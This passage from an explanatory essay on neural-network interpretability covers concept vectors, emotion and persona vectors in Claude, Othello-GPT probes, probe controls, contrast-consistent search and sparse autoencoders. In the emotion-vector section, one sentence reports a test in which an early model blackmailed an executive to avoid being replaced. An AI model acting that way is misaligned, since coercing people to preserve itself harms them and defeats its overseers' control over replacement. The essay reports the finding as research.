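where $h(x)$ is the photograph's activation and $g$ is the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a zebra score. $S(x)$ is positive if a small push along $v$ raises the score. The final result is the fraction of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive, so if the push helps on 90 photographs out of 100, stripes get 0.9.

A set of photographs chosen at random also produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs for comparison. They keep a concept only if its results differ reliably from 0.5. This check removed a result for "dotted", which had scored high for zebras at one layer.

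The surviving results included welcome associations, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras, and less welcome ones, such as "female" with aprons. Kim and colleagues also tested the method in a case where they could work out the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions, some of them wrong, written into the images. They then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The concept scores closely matched the results of this test.

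They also studied a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and in mild cases it was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to give the aneurysms less weight. Outside-in work suited this problem because the doctor's question was whether the network used the signs that doctors use, and answering it required the doctors' own categories.

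A concept vector depends on the photographs used to make it. Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The three top-ranked pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because the executives in the photographs wore suits.

### Who writes the list?

Recent studies apply the difference of means to long lists of psychological words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compiled a list of 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". Claude then wrote 12 short stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, for a total of more than 200,000 stories.

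The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They subtracted the average for all emotions from the average for each one. The resulting vectors still partly reflected things other than emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the directions in which activations on emotionally neutral text varied most and removed them from the emotion vectors.

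People wrote the list of categories, and the model wrote the examples. The model's training therefore influenced what "brooding" covered, but not whether it was a category.

When a user reports taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose increases, even though the rest of the sentence stays the same. The vectors also affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which an early version of the model blackmailed an executive 22% of the time to avoid being replaced.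 Adding "desperate" raised that rate, and adding "calm" lowered it.

This is strong evidence that the directions affect what the model does, but much weaker evidence that the model divides emotions into these 171 categories. If the researchers had added "hangry" to the list, they would have got a vector for that too. Steering with it might well have made the model's writing hungry and irritable, even if the model had no such category and the vector was just a mixture of two others. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model uses these categories. They point out that a similar method could extract many other kinds of concepts, and they chose emotions because emotions seem to affect how AI assistants behave.

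Persona vectors apply the same idea to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a researcher describes a trait in ordinary language, and an automated procedure produces activations with and without the trait and takes the difference between their means. Developers can use the resulting vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait. A later version uses the Big Five, a standard model of human personality, and extracts two vectors for each of its five dimensions. The procedure automates nearly everything except the choice of traits, which psychologists had made for the Big Five version long before language models existed.

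Some of this work has the aim that Buzsáki criticised in neuroscience. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a study of emotion circuits, opens its summary with the question of whether researchers can locate emotion in a language model "the way neuroscientists map functional regions in the brain".

### Black and white, or mine and yours

It is hard to tell good categories of emotion from bad ones, because nobody knows what the right answer would look like. The network that learned to predict Othello moves is a better test. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change squares far from where the disc was placed.

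In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model was given only lists of moves, such as "C5" or "D6", without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and only 0.01% of the time after. Memorising whole games could not explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

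They then looked for the board. For each square, they trained a probe to tell from the activations whether the square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly. They were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, against about 27% for the same probes on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, which is itself a small network:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h))$$

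Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. The probe's error fell to 1.7% at the best layer but stayed at about 26% on the untrained network, so the probe was not computing the board on its own.

Li and colleagues also altered activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different board, then checked whether the network predicted legal moves for that board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. They concluded that the network had a nonlinear representation of the board.

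This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but they had searched for the wrong category. The reason is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose that for one square the network stores +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, so there are four cases:

| Player to move | Disc on the square | Owner | Stored value |
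|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| Black | White | Yours | −1 |
| White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 |

If the four cases are equally common, black discs average (+1 − 1)/2 = 0 and white discs average (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, so the difference of means is zero. A linear probe on this number does no better than chance, because black and white discs are equally likely to have the value +1. But if the researcher relabels the same discs as "mine" and "yours", the averages are +1 and −1, and the number separates the two groups perfectly.

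The same reasoning roughly predicts how badly a linear probe should do. Over a whole game, about half the squares are empty. A probe that recognises the empty squares and guesses the colour of every disc should be right on about 50% + 25% = 75% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports this as its best accuracy from linear probes for black and white.

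The nonlinear probe could succeed because the colour can still be recovered from the stored value if one knows whose turn it is. Let $a$ be the stored value, and let $t$ be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then $a \times t$ is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. No weighted sum of $a$ and $t$ can distinguish the colours, because no straight line separates the black discs, where $(a, t)$ is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), from the white discs, where it is (−1, 1) or (1, −1). A small network can compute the product, and Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe had learned to do so.

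The best accuracy of each probe, across the layers that Nanda and colleagues tested, was as follows:

| Method | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the likeliest state for that square and move | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

With the right categories, the simple probe did slightly better than the powerful one had with the wrong categories. It also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues could change the owner of a disc by adding one direction to the activations. This left 0.10 errors per position, which was about as good as Li and colleagues' more complicated procedure.

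### How the better category turned up

Nanda got there because the original result bothered him, not by going through a list of alternative categories. In his first write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he explains that neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can easily read off directions, so it seemed odd that the network would use information that no linear probe could find. Others had disagreed about whether the representation was linear. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing the colours from something linear, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, thought that the representation was nonlinear.

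Nanda started by copying activations from one game into another to see which ones changed the prediction. He noticed that some neurons were active on every other move, on the odd moves in some games and the even moves in others. One neuron in layer 5 responded on odd moves to a white disc on D1 with a black disc on E2, and on even moves to the same pattern with the colours swapped. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc belonging to the player whose turn it was.

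He then trained one black-and-white probe on only the odd moves and another on the even moves. Both probes were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites. A probe trained on all the moves at once averaged the two directions, which cancelled out.

The best-known correction to an outside-in search came from an inside-out step, in which somebody looked at neurons and asked what activated them. But outside knowledge also played a part. Nanda had learned to play Othello first, and found this helpful. "Mine" and "yours" are also ordinary human categories. Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour, so someone who thought hard about the task could have guessed that a network playing both sides would ignore colour. Poeppel and Adolfi had this kind of outside knowledge in mind when they described the barn owl.

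Nanda and colleagues took the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". They also doubted that there is always a fact about which category is natural. For example, gravity depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a neuron in a network that computes gravity holds that square, one could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. The answer seems clearer in Othello, because using "mine" and "yours" makes the network simpler both to read and to steer.

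Even the right category did not explain everything the network does. Late in a game, the network often had the legal moves before the probes could read the whole board correctly, which suggests that it had also learned some shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues also found a readable category for discs that the latest move had just flipped. The probes' 99.6% accuracy on "mine" and "yours" would have given them no reason to look for it.

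### Finding a category the network does not use

A search can also go wrong in the opposite way, by finding a concept that the network doesn't represent. The nonlinear probe for black and white is a mild example. It scored 98.7% on a distinction that the network seems to have stored in another form. A probe with enough capacity could even extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board state from it, and its success would show only that the activations contained the moves.

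*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this danger. At the time, probes could read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, with about 97% accuracy. But a probe can get many words right by memorising them. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, it could learn that "walk" gets the tag "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

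For a control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Walk" might get tag 17, and it keeps that tag wherever it appears. They then train the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. These have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only succeed by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang subtract one accuracy from the other and call the result selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

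A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes would have seemed equally informative on the real task alone. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4.

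Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to this one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it must always have the same tag. This makes the control unlike any natural language, and the ideal probe for it is one that only memorises. This seems to me to limit what selectivity can establish, because a probe that can memorise random tags has not necessarily memorised the real ones. Low selectivity is a reason to distrust a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe's result is wrong.

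Even a very selective probe may be detecting something simpler than the researcher thinks. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated several well-known studies without a language model. He used static word vectors, such as GloVe's, which are computed once from how often words occur near one another. He represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order. These averages distinguished twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them, with AUROC scores of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Stories about grief share vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears. (Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so he used a similar set from another model.)

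Barenholtz got a more mixed result for places. Probes on Meta's Llama-2 explained 88 to 91% of the variation in places' coordinates, while word vectors explained 50 to 59%. Llama-2 clearly contained more information, but much of its advantage came from putting places in the right country. Neither method was good at ordering places within a country, as a real map would require.

His results undermine the inference that if a probe can read emotion at some point in a model, the model has a concept of emotion that goes beyond word associations. He explicitly leaves the steering experiments aside, and his results don't challenge them. The case for Claude's emotion vectors therefore depends more on what happens when researchers add them than on how well they detect emotions.

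Intervention matters because a network can contain information that it never uses. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) shows this with smaller versions of Othello-GPT. A one-layer version still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger versions. Yet interventions indicated that it did not use this information to choose its next move, while a four-layer version did, a difference that probes alone would have missed.

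Interventions can mislead too. Nanda was wary of Li and colleagues' original method because an optimiser that can change the activations in any way can easily push a network into states unlike anything in its normal operation, so he was reassured that adding a single direction also worked. Failed interventions are just as hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues had to intervene at several layers before Othello-GPT's predictions changed reliably, perhaps because later layers still received information about the original board from the layers before the change. A researcher who tried only one layer might have wrongly concluded that the network did not use this information.

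The choice of examples can distort the results even when the category is sensible. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined methods that explain an image network by comparing its outputs with concepts that people have labelled in a separate set of pictures. Different sets of pictures led to very different explanations. Jayabahu's lie-detection probe had a similar problem. It worked on the conversations that supplied its examples but gave backwards answers on others.

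Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the things they were supposed to explain. If a network is better at recognising bedrooms than pillows, it would be strange to say that it recognises bedrooms by their pillows. Existing methods used hundreds or thousands of concepts, but explanations with more than about 32 were much less useful to people. An outside-in list that is short enough to read may therefore leave out most of what the network uses.

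### A search without truth labels

All these methods need labeled examples, which is a problem when nobody knows the right labels. Researchers want to know whether a language model internally represents a claim as true, including claims that people cannot check. Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find this out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, using a method called contrast-consistent search.

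They take a question, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two is true, but the method does not need to know which. It records an activation for each version, and then removes the average difference between the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word is there. Finally, it trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that make the following sum small:

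$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

This is closer to inside-out discovery than an ordinary probe is, because researchers don't label which answers are true. But they still choose the questions, write the contrasting answers, and choose the property that is supposed to single out truth. They also have to decide at the end which side of the direction means "true", because a probe that gives 1 to every false answer can also bring the loss to zero. Researchers studying the chess program AlphaZero later went further by taking their contrasts from better and worse lines of play in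 the program's own search.

Burns and colleagues relied on the idea that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that arbitrary features can be consistent too. Suppose each question also mentions what someone called Alice thinks the answer is. A probe for "agrees with Alice" gives 1 to one version and 0 to the other, so its loss is zero, however often Alice is wrong. The feature need not relate to the answers at all. A probe that gives (1, 0) to every question about animals and (0, 1) to every other question also has zero loss.

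So the loss does not favour truth over these alternatives, and the probe is likely to find whichever one is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same point about the step that removes the difference between "Yes" and "No". Once that step has removed the most prominent difference within the pairs, the method relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge. Researchers can check this assumption on questions with known answers, but not on the questions for which they wanted the method.

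## How does dictionary learning let a network's activations propose categories?

Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but it still starts from the category of truth. Dictionary learning needs only a network's activations on a large amount of ordinary text. It learns a set of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them.

### Sparse coding of photographs

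The method began as a theory of vision. In the primary visual cortex, neurons known as simple cells each respond to an edge or bar at a particular position, angle and width. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), suggested that such cells are what one should expect if the brain describes each image with a few elements from a large stock. They wrote an image $I$ as a sum of small pictures $\phi_i$, each with its own strength $a_i$, and looked for the pictures and strengths that minimise

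$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt image. The second adds a penalty for every nonzero strength, such as $S(a) = |a|$, so it favours descriptions that use few pictures. The number $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

They ran this on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest, and the algorithm learned 192 small pictures. The vast majority looked like edges or bars in one part of the patch, much like the patterns that simple cells respond to. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch, and most of these don't resemble the patterns that any known cell responds to.

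Olshausen and Field did not build edges into their algorithm, but they could recognise success because physiologists had already recorded from simple cells. Nobody has a comparable set of known answers for a large language model.

A follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), considered dictionaries with more elements than the input has dimensions. The elements then overlap, and many combinations of them can build the same image. Favoring sparsity selects a combination with only the elements that the image needs.

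### From photographs to activations

Olshausen and Field ran this algorithm on photographs, not brain recordings, and then compared the result with the brain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead takes another network's activations as input, so its dictionary describes how that network responds to text.

Two groups brought SAEs to wide attention in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied them to two small open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic studied a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, training SAEs on 8 billion activations of its 512 neurons. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features.

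An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, with one number for each unit, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, z + b$$

Each row of the table $W_e$ is a pattern that one unit looks for. The encoder takes the dot product of this pattern with the activation, adds that unit's entry in $c$, and replaces negative results with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its strength. The offset $b$ is the same for every activation, so the units only have to account for what varies. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

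$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term is again the reconstruction error. Minimising it alone is not enough, because an SAE with more units than dimensions could copy activations perfectly with meaningless units. The second term, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths and so pushes most of them to zero. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the directions must have a fixed length for this to work. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, without using fewer units.

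The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of active units, even when it has found the right ones. Suppose that only one unit is active, that its correct strength is 2 and that $\lambda$ is 0.4. The loss is then $(2-z)^2 + 0.4z$, which is lowest at $z = 1.8$ rather than at 2.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the $K$ largest results and sets the rest to zero:

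$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(h - b)\big), \qquad L = \|h - \hat h\|^2$$

Researchers can now choose the number of active units directly, instead of trying values of $\lambda$ until the number comes out right. Using this method, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million units on activations from GPT-4. When they replaced the activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares using the reconstructions with erasing the layer's activations. This measure makes reconstructions look better than they are, because erasing a whole layer does so much damage.

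### Three directions in two dimensions

A small example shows what the encoder can and can't do. The decoder has three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same directions, and its offsets are zero. To encode an activation, it takes the activation's dot product with each direction and replaces negative results with zero.

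| Concepts present | Activation | Dot products | Strengths | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, at strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) |
| First and second, at strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| All three, at strength 1 each | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When only one concept is present, the encoder recovers it exactly. The activation's dot product with each of the other two directions is −1, and the encoder sets negative values to zero. Two dimensions can therefore represent three concepts without error, as long as only one is present at a time.

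With two concepts present, the encoder activates the right units, but at half the correct strength. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each concept subtracts 0.5 from the other's result. Training can't fully fix this, because no encoder weights would give correct results for every concept alone and every pair. When all three concepts are present at equal strength, their directions cancel. Shi and colleagues point out that, in this same arrangement, the activation is then identical to one with no concepts present, so no method could tell the two apart.

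With two concepts, the activation still contains enough information to identify them. Because the three directions add up to zero, strengths of (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1), (3, 3, 2) and so on all produce the activation (0.5, 0.87). The first has the smallest total and uses the fewest units, so a search for the sparsest answer would find it. Olshausen and Field's algorithm searched this way for each image's strengths, whereas an SAE computes them in one quick calculation.

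Bricken and colleagues had tried several of the slower methods but preferred the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a slower method might be "too strong", recovering concepts that the language model cannot access. A language model works by dot products followed by a simple nonlinear step, so an encoder of the same kind should find roughly the concepts that later layers can access. This argument is sensible but needs testing, and Shi and colleagues note that a later paper repeated it and left the testing to others.

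Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Each active concept then disturbs the others only slightly, but the disturbances add up, so dictionary learning depends on only a few concepts being active at once. If a network uses thousands of concepts on every token, an SAE will still return a sparse description, but an incorrect one.

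### What researchers set by hand

Researchers choose the dictionary size, the degree of sparsity, the layer and the text, and they can't make these choices just by minimizing the loss. With a large enough dictionary, an SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active unit at a time, by giving each activation its own direction. Gao and colleagues point out that such a dictionary would have no structure, despite its ideal score.

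Gemma Scope 2, a collection that Google released in December 2025 for its open Gemma 3 models, illustrates these choices. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe SAEs for three places in every layer, mostly with about 16,000 or 256,000 units, and with a target of 10 or 100 active at a time. At four selected depths, they also offer dictionaries of up to a million units. They trained the SAEs on text resembling Gemma 3's own training data. For the versions of Gemma that answer questions, they continued training the SAEs on real users' prompts and Gemma's replies.

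*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs on up to 500 million activations from three open models, after removing the marker that opens each text and any activation more than ten times the usual size. This filtering is routine and easy to overlook, but it means the SAEs could not learn a unit for a concept that appeared only in the removed activations.

The size of a dictionary is also a poor measure of how many concepts a network has, because many units "die", meaning they permanently stop activating during training. An Anthropic dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, of which about 12 million were still alive. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units could die without preventive measures. They reduced this to 7% by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and training the dead units to reconstruct the remaining error.

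The study of Claude's emotions began with a list of 171 words, but nobody supplies a list of concepts to train an SAE. Training relies on more general assumptions instead. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats each type of SAE as a set of implicit assumptions about how concepts are distributed. It adds that the same SAE can produce very different concepts when trained from a different random start.

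### The versions in use in 2026

*Diminishing Returns* compares four types of SAE: the original one with an L1 penalty and three newer ones.

BatchTopK relaxes the rule that every activation gets exactly $K$ units. A token in a dense legal argument may involve more concepts than a comma. If $K$ is 80 and the SAE processes a batch of 2,048 activations, BatchTopK keeps the 163,840 largest strengths across the batch, so some activations get more than 80 units and others fewer.

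JumpReLU gives each unit its own threshold, learned in training. The encoder sets results below the threshold to zero and leaves results above it unchanged. The penalty counts the active units instead of adding up their strengths, so it doesn't shrink those strengths. Both collections in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 and a similar one for Meta's Llama 3.1, use JumpReLU.

Sparsity can lead an SAE to merge concepts that the network represents separately. If a network represents "polite" and "request" separately, training may still favour a single unit for "polite request", because it can replace two units. Matryoshka SAEs address this by reconstructing each activation several times, for example with the first thousand units alone, then with the first four thousand, and so on. Some reconstructions use the early units without the more specialised later ones, which pushes the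 early units towards general categories. Gemma Scope 2 combines this method with JumpReLU.

In all these types, the error term gives most weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, whether or not the rest of the network responds to them. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that used 593 units for a cluster around one such direction. Replacing the model's values along that direction, after the first token, barely changed the output. An "end-to-end" SAE, which learns to preserve the model's output and later activations, used two units for the same cluster. End-to-end training partly meets Buzsáki's demand that a pattern should matter to the rest of the system. McDougall and colleagues gave a few of their SAEs a short period of training with a similar aim.

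### Factorisation and transcoders

An SAE splits a table of numbers in much the same way as the 2015 study of the auditory cortex did. With one activation in each row of a table $X$, and leaving out the offset, it finds

$$X \approx ZD$$

where $Z$ holds the strengths and $D$ the directions. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for the same kind of product but allows no negative numbers in either $Z$ or $D$. Its parts can therefore add up but never cancel, which often makes them easier to interpret. The study that found a food component in the visual cortex relied on the same restriction.

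An SAE applies this restriction only to the strengths. Its directions must be able to include negative numbers, as two of the three in the example do, because a language model's activations usually include them. Non-negative factorisation also typically uses fewer parts than there are dimensions, and it has to solve for the strengths again when new data arrive, whereas an SAE's encoder can process new text immediately.

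Language researchers combined the two approaches well before 2023. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study that applied a sparse, non-negative method to lists of numbers representing words. People then tried to spot the one word that didn't belong in a group that otherwise scored high on one dimension. Their precision was 92% with the sparse method and 46% with a standard factorisation without these constraints.

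Transcoders change what the dictionary has to explain. Each layer of a language model contains a block, the MLP, that takes in an activation $x$, puts combinations of its numbers through a nonlinear function and produces an output $y$. Researchers could train one SAE on $x$ and another on $y$, but this would not tell them how the features in one produce the features in the other. A transcoder reads $x$ and learns to predict $y$:

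$$z = \sigma(W_e x + c), \qquad \hat y = W_d\, z + b, \qquad L = \|y - \hat y\|^2$$

where $\sigma$ is a function such as TopK or JumpReLU that keeps most units at zero. Each unit thus links a pattern in the block's input to an effect on its output. If researchers hold fixed the part of the network that moves information between tokens, the direct connections between transcoder units in different layers become simple multiplications, which makes it much easier to trace how a model arrives at an answer. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders for every layer, and for the two smallest models it has cross-layer versions that model all the MLP blocks together. The units may be less novel than they look, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of them are ordinary neurons "in disguise".

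### What comes out

An SAE produces a numbered list of units. Each entry has the unit's direction and, once researchers have run text through the SAE, the inputs that activated it most strongly. The next table imitates such a list. The texts come from real features that Peng and colleagues collected from three dictionaries, but the directions are borrowed from the example above because real ones are too long to print.

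| Unit | Direction | Some inputs that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | "Why are People In Mexico Taking To The Streets?"; "Sometimes Silence Is The Best Form Of Protest" |
| 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | "Doing nothing is the worst thing Congress can do"; "There is no action whatsoever in this bill" |
| 2 | (−0.5, −0.87) | "clashes between the Blues and Greens in Constantinople"; "reconoció formalmente al emperador romano de Oriente" |

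The groups have no names yet, and their order usually means nothing. Readers will probably interpret the third row as being about the Byzantine Empire, but the SAE has only put an English phrase and a Spanish one in the same group.

The groups don't always match the categories a person would choose. Cunningham and colleagues found a unit that responds only to apostrophes, but not to all of them, since other units covered those in "we'll" and "don't". The first unit helps the model predict the "s" in words like "let's", so the division makes sense for a model that predicts the next token.

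Feature 3450 in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary responds mostly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. In a random sample of text, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and another feature was active in exactly those places. The model also receives many Arabic characters as two separate tokens. Feature 3450 typically responds to the second and feature 3399 to the first. A researcher who trained a probe for Arabic would have had no reason to separate the two halves of a character, but the model has to predict each one.

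## Are the categories that dictionary learning proposes the network's own?

A category as odd as half of an Arabic character may not be the network's own, because the SAE's random starting point, size, training text and built-in assumption about what a concept looks like could each have shaped it. Researchers can find out how much each one matters by changing it while keeping the network the same.

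### A different random start

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a "seed" that researchers can set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 units each on activations from Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seeds.

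The order of the units in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each unit in one SAE with a unit in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions it is close to 0 for almost any two random directions. They counted a feature as shared if the algorithm chose the same partner for it when comparing encoder patterns as when comparing decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

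By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. With seven more SAEs, about 35% of features still appeared in just one of the nine. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 units shared 30% of their features.

Some of the features without a partner were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted its activity well. The algorithm could only pair it with a unit that responded to fragments of longer words. Someone who had trained only the other SAE would have missed the country-name feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

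Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with 16,384 units each, again changing only the seed, and checked how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the other 95. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. A higher figure than Paulo and Belrose's is to be expected, since the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions.

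The features that come back also matter more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. These stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features barely changed either measure, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Unstable features also tend to be more superficial. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions and in 11% of those for stable features.

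Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. The position of a house can be described equally well by how far north and east it lies or by how far north-east and north-west. In the same way, the unstable features of different SAEs pointed in different directions but filled largely the same region of activation space. This is evidence against pure noise, but by one measure the region covers about 60% of the available dimensions, so agreement about the region is much weaker than agreement about a direction.

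Other researchers have tried to make the features more consistent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose that researchers routinely report the average similarity between two dictionaries after the best one-to-one pairing:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} |a_i \cdot a'_j|$$

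where $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the directions in the two dictionaries, all of length 1, and $n$ is the number of pairs. They reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs on a language model's activations. This is an average similarity, not a share of matching features, so it does not contradict the 42%. Fel and colleagues, in a 2025 paper on what they call Archetypal SAEs, instead tie the dictionary's directions to typical points in the data. Song and colleagues warn that such constraints may buy stability at the cost of what the dictionary can represent.

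Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable SAE by pooling the features of several runs and using those most likely to recur to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE.

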